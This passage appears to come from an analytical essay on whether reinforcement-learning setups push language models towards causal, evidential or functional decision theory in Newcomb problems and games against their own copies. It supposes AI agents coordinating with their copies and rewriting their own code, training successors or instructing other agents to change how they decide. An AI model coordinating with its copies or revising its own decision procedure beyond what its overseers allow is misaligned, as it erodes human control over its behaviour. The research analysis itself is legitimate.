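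The causal prediction also requires some variation in behaviour. If all 16 answers cooperate, each scores the group average and training changes nothing. Under these payoffs, a model that chose the best policy for all its copies to follow would always cooperate, so training would have no defections to reinforce. The researchers suggest this as a defence against being trained to defect, but also describe how different payoffs could make it fail. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 2, the expected reward would be 3p − 2p², where p is the probability of cooperating. The best shared policy would then be to cooperate 75% of the time. A model that cannot randomise reliably would stray from this probability, and training would gradually push it towards always defecting.

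### Newcomb-like situations are rare in training

Most training tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code, involve no predictor or copy of the model. CDT and EDT recommend the same acts in these tasks, so the reward cannot favour either theory. On this view, a model's answer to Newcomb's problem comes from its training text, its instructions and chance. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* suggests that models may one-box because one-boxing is more common among people who write about decision theory online.

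Suppose one training episode in a million is Newcomb-like, and two-boxing earns 5 less there. The average reward of a two-boxing policy is then lower by

5 / 1,000,000 = 0.000005.

If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 across episodes, a method that compares the average rewards of two policies needs about 320 billion episodes per policy before the difference is twice its standard error.

A method that credits single acts gets a clearer signal because it compares acts within the rare Newcomb-like episodes, but a run of 10 million episodes contains only about ten of these. If a policy one-boxes half the time and a version of REINFORCE subtracts the average reward of 7.5, each Newcomb-like episode moves the policy's parameter by +1.25 or −3.75 with equal probability, before scaling by the learning rate. Ten episodes move it by −12.5 on average, towards two-boxing, with about a 5% chance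 that the total movement is towards one-boxing.

In a neural network, ordinary episodes also change the parameters that affect this choice. If each episode moves the same parameter randomly, with a standard deviation of 2.5, the total from 10 million episodes has a standard deviation of about 7,900, which is much larger than a shift of 12.5. The Kimi experiment used 32 × 16 × 70 = 35,840 sampled answers, all in Newcomb-like games. If one episode in a million is Newcomb-like, ordinary training would need about 36 billion episodes to include as many.

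Current models fit this view fairly well. When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the correct decision theory, each chose functional decision theory in all 100 attempts. Even before training, when Kimi answered against CDT, it mostly favoured similar theories, which are popular on LessWrong, over EDT. Training on single acts would have pushed the models towards CDT. One of DTBench's developers commented that the trend among stronger models suggests AI companies are not yet doing much of the relevant multi-agent training.

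Training can still shape how a model acts in situations it rarely encounters, because the model can learn a general procedure from ordinary decisions and apply it to unusual ones. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) first elicited a model's probabilities for different outcomes. It then varied the payoffs and wording while keeping the evidence fixed, and trained the model to choose the action with the highest expected utility. In experiments on 20 datasets, the improvement carried over in many cases to subjects and wordings that the training had not included. If a model applied this procedure literally to Newcomb's problem, it would estimate the probability that the opaque box is full, hold that probability fixed across both choices, and take both boxes, even if no training example had mentioned a predictor.

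Newcomb-like situations may also become more common. Oesterheld points out that successful software normally exists in many copies, and he expects future AI systems to interact with their copies more flexibly. If developers train agents to work in groups, Newcomb-like episodes would then become a regular part of training.

### A capable system may revise its own procedure

If an agent understands that its way of making decisions reduces its reward, it can try to change how it decides. It might rewrite its code, train a successor or write instructions for other agents that act on its behalf. The decision theory it first got from training would then matter less. Oesterheld notes that CDT and EDT both recommend changing oneself to follow a slightly different theory. Even someone convinced that one of them is correct might therefore not want to build it into an AI, though they could also leave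 the revision to the AI.

An agent uses its current theory to judge which revisions are worthwhile. Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself in June and faces two Newcomb problems. One predictor will read its code in July, and the other read it in May and foresaw any rewriting. Committing to one-box in the July problem would cause that predictor to fill its box, so the agent commits and gets 10. Nothing it does in June can affect the May predictor's box, so it still two-boxes there and gets 5. An EDT agent that one-boxes in both problems gets 20 in total, while the CDT agent gets 15. Decision theorists call the CDT agent's revised theory "son-of-CDT".

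The same difference appears with copies. The revised CDT agent will cooperate with copies it makes after June, because its revision causes them to cooperate, but it will defect against a copy that split off in May.

An EDT agent also has reasons to revise itself, and the timing matters. When both boxes are transparent, for example, it gains by committing to leave the $1,000 behind, but only if it commits before it sees the million.

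An agent may also be unable to bind itself to a new procedure. Philosophers disagree about whether losses that affect only such agents count against a decision theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) described cases in which agents who cannot bind themselves choose a disastrous sequence of acts by following standard decision theory, and argued that this does not count against the theory. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. For a designer, the practical question is whether the system can bind itself. A language model that cannot change its weights may decide in one conversation to cooperate with its copies, but the decision has no effect on conversations that do not include it.

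Commercial incentives could also lead developers to do the revising. One commenter on the Kimi experiment expected companies to have strong commercial reasons to make their AIs coordinate well. Another answered that AIs acting on son-of-CDT would already satisfy those incentives. Someone replied that training models to cooperate with their copies would probably also push them towards EDT or functional decision theory, since those are the main theories they already know that support cooperation. A further comment suggested that developers could easily teach a model a simpler rule, such as considering a decision from the developer's perspective. All three procedures could produce the same behaviour in training but different choices when the model faces a predictor that the developer had not planned for.

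### What the features of training push towards

It is more useful to ask about particular features of training than about reinforcement learning in general.

| Feature of training | Pushes towards |
|---|---|
| Shared parameters, each copy credited with its own reward | defecting against copies, unless the copies also share their random draws |
| Shared parameters, joint credit | cooperating with copies |
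| Reward for the act on sight | the choice recommended by the grader's theory |
| Reward for the outcome | one-boxing against an act predictor, two-boxing against a policy predictor if the method credits single acts |
| Many deployed copies, with retraining on the results | the best reply to the previous model, such as two-boxing |
| Many deployed copies, with selection between whole models | the policy whose copies do best together |
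| Logged data | whatever the correlations in the log favour |

Logged data can favour either choice even when every predictor in the log behaves the same way. One-boxing looked better in the earlier log from two agents, which one-boxed 90% and 10% of the time. It still does if the predictor's chance of filling the box equals the agent's chance of one-boxing, since one-boxing then averages 8.2 and two-boxing 6.8. But if the agents one-box 80% and 20% of the time, the averages swap and two-boxing looks better, because an act is then weaker evidence of which agent took it. Random noise in the weights would create similar differences within a training group, so one of the Kimi commenters thought the noise might reinforce one-boxing.

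### Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

The Kimi experiment shows that one kind of training can change a model's stated decision theory. It used only games against copies and credited each answer separately, so we can't tell from it how much of the effect would remain in ordinary training. Researchers could mix the same games into ordinary tasks in different proportions, from every episode down to one in a million, and repeat the DTBench questions each time. They could also train a second copy of the model with joint credit. If the separately credited model moved towards CDT and the jointly credited one moved away from it, the cause would be the way training assigns credit, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

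Another experiment could distinguish the theories by changing what a model knows about itself. Before the model plays a game against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, researchers could tell it either that 100 earlier runs of the same prompt all made the same choice, without saying which, or that 90 of the 100 runs cooperated.

| Reasoning | All runs chose alike | 90 of 100 cooperated |
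|---|---|---|
| CDT | defects | defects |
| EDT | cooperates | defects |
| Choosing a policy for all copies | cooperates | cooperates |

The evidential agent defects once it knows its own rate, because cooperating is then worth 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 and defecting is worth 1.8. Researchers would have to test each model on many stories, since a model may have learned a rule for playing prisoner's dilemmas that involves none of this reasoning.

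The write-up of the Kimi experiment proposes a contest in which one team builds a more realistic training process that makes a model favour CDT, and another tries to prevent the change. The second team could, for example, instruct the model to reason causally during training, so that it learns to do so only when instructed. This could backfire, because the instruction might cause defections that training then reinforces. A commenter suggested telling the model exactly how training computes its reward. Since training reinforces only answers that beat the group's average, a cooperative model might conclude that the prompt had misdescribed the game.

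It also remains unclear whether models act on the theories they state. One commenter pointed out a tension between the Kimi result and the trend among stronger models. If training for defection makes models endorse CDT, and stronger models endorse it less, then either the stronger models' training does not reward causal behaviour or their stated views do not match their behaviour. The commenter predicted that leading models would make choices close to functional decision theory in real decision environments, in line with their stated views. Testing this would require games in which the payoffs affect something the model is trying to achieve and the predictor runs the model itself.
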